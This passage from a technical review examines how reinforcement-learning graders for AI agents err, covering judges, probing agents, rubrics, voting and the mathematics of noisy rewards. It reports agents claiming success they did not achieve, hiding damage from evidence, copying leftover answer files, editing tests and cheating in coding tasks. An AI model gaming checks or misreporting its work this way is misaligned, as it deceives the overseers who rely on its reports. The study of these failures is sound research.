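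A judge doesn't need such a program, but like the policy, it often sees only part of the workspace's state. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, lists files, databases and memory among the parts that may not be visible. A judge that sees only screenshots or a transcript has to infer them.

### Two ways to grade one invoice rollout

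Suppose nobody has written a script for the invoice task. The policy prints the payment policy, runs a short program over the 40 invoices and gets the output "11 overdue, total 12480". The program saves overdue.csv without an error, and the policy reports that the file lists all 11 overdue invoices. But the program overwrote the previous row each time it saved a new one, so the file contains only one invoice and the total.

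A judge that has only the transcript sees the commands, their output and the final message, all of which suggest success. It can find the fault only by noticing the bug in the program. A grading agent that opens overdue.csv immediately sees that the file has only one row.

Now suppose the program saves all 11 rows but counts from the invoice date instead of the delivery date. The transcript contains both the payment policy and the line of code that contradicts it, so a careful reader could catch the mistake. The agent that opens overdue.csv sees 11 plausible rows. To find the mistake, it would have to recalculate the due dates, which is most of the original task. It might also misread the payment policy in the same way.

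| Fault in the rollout | Judge with the transcript | Agent that opens the files |
|---|---|---|
| The save command failed, but the policy claims success | Sees the error message | Finds no file |
| The program saved only one row | Has to spot the bug in the code | Sees it in overdue.csv |
| The program counted from the wrong date | Can compare the code with the payment policy | Has to recalculate the dates |
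| The policy deleted the invoices afterwards | Sees the command | Sees it if it lists the folder |
| The policy copied the total from a leftover answer file | Sees the command | Can't tell |

A grader with both the transcript and the files could catch all five faults. Agent World Model's judge gets similar coverage from a transcript and a comparison of database states. But a grader can still overlook or misinterpret the evidence it has.

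### Sending an agent to look

Dai and colleagues' ProRe system sends a second agent to inspect the phone after each rollout. A language model called the reasoner first predicts what should be true if the task succeeded. For example, if the task was to take two photos, the gallery should contain two new ones. The reasoner then gives the second agent a probing task, such as finding the new photos. The agent carries it out and summarises both the rollout and its own findings as short claims. The reasoner discards irrelevant claims, checks whether the rest confirm or contradict each other, and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

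This approach relies on probing being easier than doing the original task. On AndroidWorld, the same agent completed 66.7% of the probing tasks but 53.6% of the original tasks, and it needed 6.2 steps for a probe versus 14.7 for an original task. Still, a third of the probes failed. For example, an agent that opens the wrong album and finds no photos may report what looks like proof that the original task failed.

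Dai and colleagues collected more than 3,000 rollouts from three phone benchmarks and treated each benchmark's own checks as the truth. Averaged over rollouts from three policies, ProRe was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 88.4% for the best earlier method, which judged the transcript alone. The improvement was 5.2 points on AndroidWorld and 1.5 on AndroidLab.

They also added the parts of the system one at a time. The percentages are shares of all rollouts.

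| Version | Failures it passed | Successes it failed |
|---|---|---|
| No probing | 7.7% | 3.4% |
| Probing with a simple instruction | 2.6% | 7.9% |
| Full system, with repeated probing | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Simple probing removed two thirds of the false positives but more than doubled the false negatives, probably because some probes failed. The full system reduced both kinds of error, but the percentages are consistent with a set of only about 116 rollouts, in which 2.6% is three rollouts.

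The choice of models mattered as much as the method. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the reasoner and a small model specialised in phone use as the prober, accuracy was 93.1% even without repeated probing. Replacing the reasoner with GPT-5 reduced accuracy to 86.2%, and replacing the prober with the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-VL reduced it to 85.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88.8% without any probing, so a grader that probes can be less accurate than one that doesn't.

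ProRe costs about $0.06 per rollout, so grading the 128,000 rollouts in Ivison and colleagues' training run would cost about $7,700, more than twice what they paid to rent the sandboxes. Dai and colleagues left reinforcement learning with ProRe to future work, so the accuracy figures are for a grader that no policy had trained against.

### Letting the policy choose the evidence

The policy is already in the workspace and can identify what it changed, so it could collect the evidence itself. *SmartSnap* (2025), from the Youtu-Agent Team at Tencent, trains a policy to do this. After finishing a phone task, the policy picks the steps that best prove it succeeded. Each piece of evidence is an action and the phone's direct response. The policy submits only the step numbers, and software copies those steps from the record, so the policy can't rewrite them.

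The team explains why a grader needs more evidence than the policy's own summary or a final screenshot. A policy that writes its own summary has an incentive to leave out failures. A final screenshot may show only the home screen, because the policy went back there after filling in a form. Some tasks also require comparing the screen before and after an action.

If the record contains no good proof, the policy can take extra steps to create some. For example, after the policy clicks "Add extension" in a browser, the dialog closes, but this doesn't prove the extension is installed. The policy can then open the toolbar and look for the new icon.

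The judge sees the instruction, the policy's final message and the chosen evidence, and it must treat anything the evidence doesn't show as not having happened. This makes it hard for the policy to get credit for success it hasn't proven, but it also lets the policy hide damage by leaving it out of the evidence. In the invoice task, the policy could submit the step that displays a correct overdue.csv and omit the later step that deletes the invoices, and the judge would assume the deletion never happened.

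The reward has four parts:

R = R_format + R_validity + R_complete + R_concise

The first part penalises submissions in the wrong format. The second adds, for example, 0.5 for relevant evidence, even if it proves that the task failed, and penalises irrelevant evidence. The third adds 1 if the policy claims success and the evidence proves it. The last subtracts a small amount for each piece of evidence.

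Under this formula, a policy that falsely claims success earns a full point if the judge mistakenly accepts the claim. If the judge rejects it, the policy still earns the same reward as if it had admitted failure and submitted the same relevant evidence. A penalty for false claims would remove the incentive to make them.

*SmartSnap* reports that task performance on AndroidLab improved by up to 26.08% for 8-billion-parameter models and 16.66% for 30-billion-parameter models. These results suggest that the reward is useful for training, but they don't measure how often the judge is right.

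### Taking a vote among rollouts

Some graders collect the answers from a group of rollouts, treat the most common one as correct and reward the rollouts that gave it, without using a judge. This works for totals and multiple-choice answers, but not for tasks like writing a letter, where no two answers will match.

Suppose the right total in the invoice task is 11,210. Of eight rollouts, three misread the payment policy and report 12,480, one reports 11,210, and the other four each report a different wrong total. The vote selects 12,480, so the three rollouts that made the same mistake earn the reward and the correct one doesn't. The other four rightly earn nothing, so half of the rewards are accurate even though the vote chose the wrong answer.

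This explains an odd result that Gupta and Joshi report from a study of this method. At the start of training, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Wrong answers rarely matched the wrong majority, so most of them correctly received no reward. The 92% is only partly reassuring, because whenever the majority is wrong, every rewarded rollout is a false positive.

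The majority is wrong more often on harder problems. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, it was wrong on about 26% of MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, and on 73% of the harder AIME 2024.

### Rubrics and failures that sound like successes

For work that a vote can't settle, developers often give the judge a rubric. The rubric for the customer letter might require the right invoice number, the right amount, a new deadline and a polite tone. Splitting the judgement into parts makes it easier to inspect but adds another source of error. The judge may misapply a criterion, or correctly apply one that doesn't match what the customer or company needs.

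Gupta and Joshi report error rates for the first problem. A weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of unmet criteria in medical rubrics and 19.8% in science rubrics, and wrongly rejected 6.8% and 4.4% of met criteria, respectively. A panel of stronger language models decided which criteria were met, so any mistake the panel shared with the judge would not count as an error. On the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items, the balanced accuracy of 18 judges ranged from 56% to 85%, where guessing would give 50%.

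Agents can make rollouts harder to judge by describing their own work. A judge may pass a rollout in which the agent greets the customer, explains its plan and confirms a booking that never went through. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) calls this error over-crediting and tries to reduce it by fitting the rubric to data.

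The method starts with a generic rubric and a set of rollouts whose true outcomes are known. A judge grades a small batch using the rubric. A language model then reads the rollouts that the judge got wrong, along with their true outcomes, and rewrites the rubric to describe visible signs of success or failure. The new version joins the pool of candidates if it does at least as well as the best rubric so far on a separate validation set. After about 200 gradings, the best rubric is frozen. From then on, the judge needs no reference, but producing the rubric took 111 rollouts with known outcomes.

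Quinn and colleagues tested both rubrics on 62 rollouts from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The judge passed nine of the 52 failed rollouts with the generic rubric and six with the fitted one. This is a reduction of one third, though they describe it as over-crediting "about half as often". The difference in overall agreement with the true outcomes wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.248). On a shopping benchmark, the number of failures passed fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47.

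The fitted rubric caught three failures that the generic rubric missed. In one, the booking tool returned "payment amount does not add up", but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. In another, the agent described the savings from downgrading some tickets but never downgraded them. In the third, it promised, without verifying the order, that a certificate was available immediately. The evidence was in the transcript each time, but the grader using the generic rubric gave more weight to the agent's confident final message.

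Giving the judge four labelled examples instead of a new rubric made it worse. It then passed 17 of the 52 failures. Quinn and colleagues think the examples made it more likely to pass fluent rollouts.

With either rubric, the judge recognised only two of the ten real successes. It passed 11 rollouts with the generic rubric and eight with the fitted one, so only 18% and 25% of its passes were correct. Picking rollouts at random would have been right 16% of the time. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024 that had also produced the rollouts, so these results are weak evidence of how often a current frontier model would pass failed rollouts. But they do show that a judge can reject most failures even when its passes are almost useless as evidence of success.

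### What a pass is worth

The value of a pass depends on how often the policy really succeeds. If a share p of rollouts succeed, and the judge accepts a share s of the successes and a share f of the failures, the share of its passes that are right is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

If a judge accepts 95% of successes and 20% of failures, the share of its passes that are right depends on how often the rollouts succeed. In 1,000 rollouts with a 10% success rate, it passes 95 of the 100 successes and 180 of the 900 failures, so only about 35% of its 275 passes are right. If half of the rollouts succeed, it passes 475 successes and 100 failures, and about 83% of its passes are right.

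At a 2% success rate, about the lowest that Barber and Denain's interviewees want at the start of training, only 9% of the attempts the same judge passes would be correct. For 90% of them to be correct at a 10% success rate, the judge could pass no more than about 1.2% of failed attempts.

The table below compares the versions of ProRe, using acceptance rates calculated from Dai and colleagues' counts. The last two columns show the results of applying the formula to these rates.

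| Grader | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Passes that are right at 10% success | Passes that are right at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented judge | 95% | 20% | 35% | 83% |
| ProRe without probing | 94% | 16% | 39% | 85% |
| ProRe with simple probing | 85% | 6% | 63% | 94% |
| Full ProRe | 95% | 5% | 66% | 95% |

Simple probing raised overall accuracy by less than one point, but it accepted far fewer failures, which made a pass a much more reliable sign of success when success is rare. It also rejected more real successes, which then can't be used as examples to learn from.

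Overall accuracy can hide these differences. One of the policies that Dai and colleagues tested completed 7.9% of its tasks, so a grader that marked every rollout as a failure would have been right 92.1% of the time. One of the transcript judges was right 93.0% of the time, and ProRe was right 96.5% of the time. The F1 score combines the share of a judge's passes that are correct with the share of successful rollouts that it passes. On this measure, the transcript judge scored 20.0 and ProRe scored 66.7.

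### Better work contains subtler errors

If a judge's error rates stayed fixed as training raised the policy's success rate, a larger share of the solutions the judge passed would be correct. But the policy's errors may also become harder to find. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this by having 15 models solve problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge each other's solutions without seeing the right answers.

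A judge's true negative rate is the share of wrong solutions it rejects. On maths, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison includes only problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong solution, so the drop can't be explained by differences in which problems each model got wrong. The same pattern appeared in all three subjects and with nearly every judge.

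Zhou and colleagues looked at the solutions to find out why. Weaker models often contradicted themselves or made other surface-level errors. Stronger models were more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, producing a tidy but wrong solution.

The drop in the true negative rate can cancel much of the benefit of a higher success rate. Suppose a judge always accepts 95% of correct solutions. If the policy succeeds 10% of the time and the judge's true negative rate is 0.68, about 25% of the solutions the judge accepts are correct. When the success rate rises to 50%, that share rises to 75% if the true negative rate stays the same, but only to 53% if it falls to 0.17.

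Zhou and colleagues compared different models rather than following one policy through training, so a policy's errors may change differently during training. Their judges were also from 2025 or earlier. A more capable judge would probably catch more of Qwen3-32B's errors, but it would also have to grade more capable policies. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o was little better than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B at judging the strongest models in their study, though both judged those models' work poorly.

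Hard problems cause the opposite error. Judges often solved the problem themselves and compared their answer with the solution, so they could reject a correct solution when their own answer was wrong. On the hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained such a mistake. In the same way, a judge that misreads the payment policy would fail a correct overdue.csv and explain in detail why it was supposedly wrong.

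### Nine judges are worth about two

If one judge is unreliable, a developer could take a majority vote of several, which works well when the judges make independent mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how independent the mistakes of nine models from seven developers are. The models decided, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli treated the most common answer from 100 people as the correct one for each item.

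The calculation starts with the average correlation φ between the errors of two judges, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make them together. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For the main set of 1,000 items, the correlation φ was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

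The panel was right on 72.0% of these items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On a second set, the best judge was right on 84.2% and the panel on 77.7%. But a developer with no reference wouldn't know which judge was best, so a panel can still protect against choosing a bad one.

Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time on the main set, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items. Kohli tried other ways of combining the votes, including weighting judges by their known accuracy, but none closed more than 11% of the gap to independent voting.

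People often disagree on these items, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. The items are also short texts rather than rollouts, and all nine models date from 2025 or earlier. A separate test in which the judges chose the better of two responses also gave 2.0 independent votes, so the problem isn't specific to one kind of question. For the invoice task, a panel would help if one judge overlooked a row, but much less if the wording of the payment policy tended to mislead all of them.

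### Empty answers and obvious cheating

Gupta and Joshi report that language-model judges can accept responses with no real content, which should be easy for any judge to reject. In one set of tests, the average acceptance rate for such responses ranged from 6.0% for OpenAI's o1 to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, and larger judges weren't consistently safer. These models are now old, but rejecting the empty responses did not require hard reasoning or evidence the judges lacked. Gupta and Joshi discuss the models among judges that compare responses with a reference, so giving a judge the right answer does not fully prevent this error.

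Judges can do well when they are given the evidence and told what to look for. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems in folders where cheating was easy. The agents could read the test cases, edit them or write the expected outputs directly into their programs. A judge then read the problem and the final program, but not the transcript, and decided whether the agent had cheated, which is a narrower task than deciding whether the program was correct.

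Gabor and colleagues found that most of the judges made few mistakes on problems with clear and correct tests, and GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made none. GPT-5, the newest judge whose errors they measured, caught every program known to use a shortcut and wrongly flagged one that didn't. A judge improved detection much more than hidden tests did, because some programs that used shortcuts passed the hidden tests too.

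The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because only 12 of the 308 programs used to compare the judges involved cheating. The rates reported for each agent imply that only about four of those 12 were on problems with clear tests. By the same calculation as for *Endless Terminals*, a judge that caught all four could still miss up to about half of such cases. People reviewed all the programs that any detection method had flagged but only some of the others, so cheating that every method missed could have gone uncounted.

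The judges did worse on the nine problems where the tests were wrong or accepted only one of several valid answers. GPT-5 missed two cases of cheating and wrongly flagged two programs. Most of these four errors were debatable. In one, an agent calculated the right value and then adjusted the number of decimal places to match each test, which Gabor and colleagues don't count as cheating.

Longer and more realistic tasks may also be harder to judge. Gabor and colleagues cite an evaluation in which METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that GPT-5 cheated in 18 of 789 runs. METR's judge missed 16.7% of the cheating runs and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the honest ones. If those rates hold across all 789 runs, a developer who withheld the reward from every flagged run would penalise about 35 honest runs and 15 dishonest ones.

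## Theory: how a grading error enters the weight update

A grader that is sometimes wrong can still move the policy in the right direction, because each weight update averages over many rollouts and some errors cancel out. Whether errors cancel depends less on how many there are than on whether the policy can influence when they happen.

### Random errors and the factor J

Suppose a grader passes a share a of failed rollouts and fails a share b of successful ones, regardless of what the rollouts contain. A failed rollout then has an expected reward of a, and a successful one has an expected reward of 1 − b. If r* is the true reward, either 0 or 1, one formula covers both cases:

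expected reward = a + (1 − a − b) r*

If the policy succeeds in a share p of its attempts, the average reward is a + (1 − a − b)p. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each reward, which on average leaves

(1 − a − b)(r* − p)

The standalone a term cancels because it raised every rollout's expected reward equally. With a perfect grader, the signal would be r* − p, so grading errors multiply it by J = 1 − a − b. J is the share of successes that pass minus the share of failures that pass, which statisticians call Youden's index.

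For example, let a be 10%, b be 20% and the policy's success rate be 25%. With a perfect grader, subtracting the mean reward gives +0.75 for a success and −0.25 for a failure. With the errors, the expected reward is 0.8 for a success and 0.1 for a failure, and the mean is 0.275. Subtracting that mean gives +0.525 and −0.175, both exactly 0.7 times the values from a perfect grader.

If J is zero, successes and failures pass equally often, so the rewards contain no information about the task. If 30% of successes and 50% of failures pass, J is −0.2 and the average update makes failures more likely.

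*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) estimates error rates for three reward models, networks trained to score answers. The table compares these models with two of the agent graders discussed earlier.

| Grader | Failures passed (a) | Successes failed (b) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRe with repeated probing, phone tasks | 5% | 5% | 0.90 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, maths | 2% | 39% | 0.59 |
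| Llama3.1-8B-ORM, maths | 22% | 32% | 0.46 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, code | 53% | 23% | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with a generic rubric, customer service | 17% | 80% | 0.03 |

The last grader's J is close to zero because it rejected successes at almost as high a rate as failures. That test included only ten successes, so the grader's true J could be well above or below zero. The rates for the reward models may be optimistic, because El Mansouri and colleagues made the wrong answers by changing numbers in correct answers or adding bugs to them, and a policy's own mistakes may be harder to spot.

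### Slower learning or a worse result

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use J to predict a whole training run. In their simplest model, the policy produces either a good or a bad solution, and its success rate p changes at the rate

η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines whether the success rate rises or falls. The success rate rises towards 100% when J is positive, stays the same when J is zero, and falls towards 0% when J is negative. As long as J stays positive, random errors affect how long learning takes but not the success rate it approaches. The success rate also doesn't change when p is zero, so a policy that never succeeds can't start learning.

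El Mansouri and colleagues, however, conclude that random errors also lower the final success rate. Their analysis includes a KL penalty, which many developers use to keep the policy close to the model it started from. The more the errors weaken the reward signal, the closer the penalty keeps the policy to that starting model.

The size of this loss depends heavily on the penalty. For a policy that starts with a 25% success rate, with the error rates from the example above and a penalty coefficient of 0.5, the formula gives a final success rate of about 88%, compared with nearly 100% for a perfect grader. With a coefficient of 0.1, both end so close to 100% that the difference is negligible. If a weakly penalised run ends lower because of random errors, it probably stopped too early.

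Both analyses assume that the true reward is either 0 or 1 and that error rates are the same for every rollout with the same true reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states these conditions explicitly and also requires that, given the true reward, the error doesn't depend on anything else about the rollout. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) derives the same factor for a reward that encourages varied solutions, and also limits it to constant error rates.

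### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

Some variants of GRPO, such as Dr. GRPO, subtract the group mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. For these, random errors multiply the average update by exactly J. El Mansouri and colleagues show that with the division, the factor is

J × (standard deviation of the true rewards) / (standard deviation of the observed rewards)

This makes false positives and false negatives matter at different times. The table applies the formula to two graders that both have a J of 0.7.

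| Policy's success rate | 30% of failures pass, no successes fail | No failures pass, 30% of successes fail |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.21 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 98% | 0.83 | 0.21 |

When successes are rare, nearly all true rewards are 0, so their standard deviation is small and dividing by it magnifies the few successes. False positives raise the standard deviation of the observed rewards, which removes most of that magnification. The people Barber and Denain interviewed accept tasks with a starting success rate of 2 or 3%, so false positives would slow learning most at the start of training.

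False negatives have the same effect near the end of training, when failures are rare. In Rad and colleagues' model, if the grader never marks a correct attempt as a failure, the remaining share of failures eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square of the number of steps, so cutting it to a tenth takes about three times as many steps. If the grader marks even a small constant share of correct attempts as failures, the same cut takes ten times as many steps.

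### One false pass on an impossible task

Solvability checks matter because, when the model can't solve a task and the grader is correct, all eight rollouts in a group score zero and produce no update.

If the grader wrongly passes one of the eight rollouts, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the false pass gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. A single real success on a very hard task would produce the same numbers. The update raises the probability of everything the policy wrote in the falsely passed rollout, even though that rollout failed the task.

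A lone pass in a group of G rollouts has an advantage of √(G − 1), so its advantage grows with group size. In the groups of 32 that Ivison and colleagues used, it is 5.57. Larger groups are also more likely to contain a false pass. If the grader passes 5% of failures, about 34% of groups of eight will contain at least one false pass, compared with about 81% of groups of 32.

DAPO's rule of discarding groups whose rewards are all equal doesn't help here, because for an impossible task it discards the harmless groups and keeps the ones with a grading error.

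If these errors are random, each false pass reinforces a different rollout, and over many groups no kind of failure gains more than another. The errors make the updates noisy but don't push the policy in any particular direction. On a solvable task, the average update still favours success because each success is more likely to pass than each failure, even when successes are so rare that most passes are false.

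### When the policy controls the error

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones, which depend on the task and on what the policy writes. The invoice script makes a systematic error when it rejects every total written as "12,480.00". The policy can learn to avoid that false negative by writing the bare digits. A systematic false positive is exploitable because the policy can learn to cause it.

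Suppose that 20% of the policy's rollouts list the overdue invoices correctly. Another 1% give the correct total above invented rows, which the script also accepts. The script rejects the remaining 79%. It therefore accepts only one in 80 incorrect rollouts and rejects no correct ones, so J is about 0.99, which makes it an almost perfect grader by the earlier analysis.

But the rollouts with invented rows get the same advantage as the correct ones. If both kinds grow in proportion until no other rollouts remain, about 95% of rollouts will do the task and 5% will invent rows. Every remaining failure will then pass, so the change in the policy will have raised a to 100% and brought J to 0, even though the script is the same.

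On a harder task, where 1% of rollouts succeed and 5% use a trick, J starts at 0.95, which still looks good. If both groups grew in proportion until they made up all the rollouts, only 17% of rollouts would do the task. If the task is impossible, there are no real successes, so every rollout the grader passes uses a trick.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, explain when this proportional growth is exact. With a KL penalty, the ideal end point of training changes how often the grader accepts the policy's answers to a task but keeps the proportions among the accepted answers, an effect they call a filter. Actual training departs from this ideal. If the policy learned each task separately, plain gradient steps would favour whichever accepted answer was already more common, which is the correct solution in the first example and the trick in the second.

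The same reasoning applies to errors that occur only some of the time. If a trick passes with probability c and the average reward is V, its average advantage before dividing by the standard deviation is c − V. On average, training therefore reinforces a trick that works half the time if the policy earns a reward on 2% of attempts, but not if it earns one on 60%. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, a trick that ruined training when it always worked did little harm when it worked half the time.

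### Predicting which errors will do harm

Egashira and colleagues propose two measurements for predicting the effect of a systematic false positive. One is how often its *trigger*, the feature that causes the error, appears before training. The other is the trigger's *conditional advantage*, the average advantage a perfect grader would give to the rollouts containing it. It is positive if those rollouts succeed more often than others and negative if less often.

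The idea was tested on arithmetic problems with a grader that accepted any output containing a chosen three-word phrase. With a perfect grader, the policy's true reward rises from about 0.2 to 0.9. Four examples show the possible outcomes.

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
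| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The phrase "to the result" occurs naturally when a model adds numbers correctly. Rewarding it encouraged a style that still gave right answers, but the policy then earned full reward whether or not its answer was right, so the reward put little pressure on it to become more accurate. "Reason step by" appears in the instructions, and rewarding it taught the policy to repeat the instructions instead of solving the problem. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage but was half as common, and the policy learned the arithmetic without using the phrase.

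Gupta and Joshi describe this predictor as the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency, but the four examples don't support a simple product. The product is −0.008 for "let me verify", which did no visible harm, and −0.017 for "reason step by", which led to total failure. A twofold difference is small for such different outcomes, so the two measurements are more informative separately.

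These experiments also don't test the most worrying cases. Egashira and colleagues chose phrases that appeared in 5 to 15% of outputs, so even a "rare" trigger in their experiment was much more common than a trick that a policy tries once in a thousand rollouts. Measuring the conditional advantage also requires knowing which rollouts really succeeded. A developer could have people check a sample, but the sample won't include a trick that hasn't appeared yet.

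### A trick that works on many tasks

The policy doesn't learn each task separately, because all tasks share the same weights. Suppose a trick works on a share u of tasks, and the policy's average reward is V on every task. Where the trick works, its advantage before dividing by the standard deviation is 1 − V. Where it doesn't, its advantage is −V. The average across all tasks is

u(1 − V) + (1 − u)(−V) = u − V

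If 30% of workspaces contain a leftover answer file, training strengthens a habit of trying to submit the contents of such a file while the average reward is below 0.3, and weakens it once the average rises above 0.3. This simplifies a result by Li and colleagues, whose full version weights each task by how often the policy tries the trick there and how strongly an update on that task carries over to the others.

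This weighting is particularly important for agents because they can inspect a workspace before acting. If an agent lists the folder and copies an answer only when it finds one, nearly all its attempts to copy are rewarded. The few failed attempts do little to discourage copying, even if only a few workspaces contain an answer file.

Li and colleagues tested the theory on 64 multiplication problems with a model of about 100,000 parameters. The grader accepted one wrong answer to each problem, which was different for every problem in some runs and the same for all of them in others. The number of grading errors was the same in both cases. Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of what the grader accepted. After training, this share fell to 2.5% when the wrong answers were all different and rose to 16% when they were the same.

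The 16% is within the margin of error of the starting value, so this run shows only that sharing kept training from removing the wrong answer. At three times the learning rate, the percentage rose by 60 points for the shared answer and still fell for the separate ones. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, the difference between shared and separate answers disappeared, which is good evidence that the shared weights caused it.

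Another experiment compared two repairs to a grader that each removed the same number of errors. Removing the shared wrong answer left the policy 8 points more accurate than removing the scattered wrong answers, and 38 points more accurate at the higher learning rate.

The theory tracks only one of several ways in which an update on one task affects another, and Li and colleagues found that the others are about as large. It also assumes the same average reward on every task, which wasn't true of their models. They planted the wrong answers before reinforcement learning began, so the experiment doesn't test how a policy finds a trick on its own.

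### Correcting the update for known error rates

If the errors are random and the developer knows their rates, the update can be adjusted. The *backward correction* replaces each reward r with

(r − a) / (1 − a − b)

Suppose a grader passes a = 10% of failed rollouts and fails b = 20% of successful ones. The corrected reward is (r − a)/J, where r is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and J = 1 − a − b = 0.7. A pass then becomes 1.29 and a fail becomes −0.14. Successful rollouts pass 80% of the time, so their corrected reward averages 1. Failed rollouts pass 10% of the time, so theirs averages 0. If J were only 0.1, the formula would multiply every difference between rewards by ten, along with the noise.

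Cai and colleagues also propose a *forward correction*, which needs only the false negative rate, b. It multiplies a rollout's contribution to the update by b if the grader passed it and by b − 1 if the grader failed it, which is 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. On average, true successes then contribute nothing and true failures contribute −J. This moves the policy in the right direction because probability taken from failures goes to successes.

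Neither correction works if the developer applies it to the rewards and then runs ordinary GRPO. Subtracting the group mean cancels any constant added to the rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any constant that multiplies them. Cai and colleagues therefore apply their corrections after the point where GRPO would normalise the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues replace the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would have been without grading errors.

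Even then, once the group mean is subtracted, the backward correction only divides every advantage by J, which is much like raising the learning rate. This can restore lost training speed and increase the reward's weight relative to a KL penalty, but it doesn't identify which passes were false.

Estimating the rates takes rollouts with known outcomes. Under El Mansouri and colleagues' bound, estimating J to within 10% of its value with 95% confidence takes about 1,800 successes and 1,800 failures when J is 0.7, and about 15,600 of each when J is 0.24, as it is for the code reward model. Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate with less effort by sending a sample of rejected answers to a small language model during training. But their method assumes that every answer the original grader passed is correct, which would be a poor assumption for generated tests, whose most common defect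 is weak checks.

A larger problem is that one pair of rates can't describe thousands of different graders. Suppose most invoice tasks have correct graders, but in one the builder misread the payment policy and stored the wrong total, which makes J negative on that task. The average J across the collection may still be 0.9, in which case the backward correction will enlarge the update by about 11% on every task, including the one where the update points the wrong way.

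Gupta and Joshi report a study in which the forward correction failed when the wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes, even though the researchers gave it the true error rates. Yet Cai and colleagues got good results when the grader's error rate depended on the answer's format. In their test, the grader wrongly rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and accepted 20% of wrong answers in every format. J was therefore always positive, at either 0.75 or 0.35. These corrections can probably tolerate error rates that vary between tasks, provided that the grader is more likely to accept correct work than wrong work on each task.

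### Long tasks

Gupta and Joshi call the lack of a theory for exploitable errors the largest gap in the field. *Wrong the Same Way* provides part of that theory for two-digit answers. An agent's rollout, by contrast, can contain hundreds of commands, all given the same advantage. A trick may require several of these commands in the right order, so how often the complete trick appears at the start of training may be a poor predictor of how soon the policy will learn it.

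The agent can also affect grading by deleting files, leaving a misleading final message or, in a badly isolated workspace, editing the tests. The error rates therefore depend on its earlier actions as well as its final answer. Partial credit complicates the mathematics further because a and b describe only passes and fails. None of these analyses can predict how many rollouts a policy will need to find an exploitable fault in a given set of generated environments.

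## Training experiments with faulty tests and answer checkers

Researchers can test this theory by taking a task with an almost perfect grader, adding errors of a known kind to the grader, and training the same model with and without those errors. They then measure the true reward with the original grader. Most of these experiments use short programming or maths problems, where a trustworthy grader is available.

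### Flipping rewards at random

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with three tests each. The reward was the share of tests that a program passed. In the main experiment, the training software sometimes swapped passes and failures on every test for all 16 rollouts of a problem, randomly choosing whether to do so each time the problem came up.

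Without inversions, the average score of Qwen3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, rose from 0.49 to about 0.89. With inversion rates of up to 20%, its score late in training stayed within 1 point of that level, and at 30% it was 2 points lower. Its best score was 8 points lower at a rate of 40% and 30 points lower at 50%. Plesner and colleagues don't name a safe error rate because each rate had only three to six runs and the results at 20% are compatible with a loss of up to 2.9 points.

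The best score depended on the pattern of errors as well as their rate. It was 0.90 with an error-free grader and 0.89 when 10% of groups had flipped results. When the software flipped results independently, the best score was 0.86 with 10% of rollouts flipped and 0.85 with 10% of individual test results flipped.

The way GRPO calculates advantages probably explains much of this difference. Inverting a whole group reverses every advantage in it, so at a rate of 10%, nine groups push the policy the right way for each one that pushes it the wrong way. Flipping rollouts independently at the same rate puts at least one error into about 81% of groups of 16. It can also create an update where there should be none. A group of 16 correct programs produces no update, even if the software inverts the whole group, but if the software flips just one rollout, that correct program gets an advantage of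 about −3.9.

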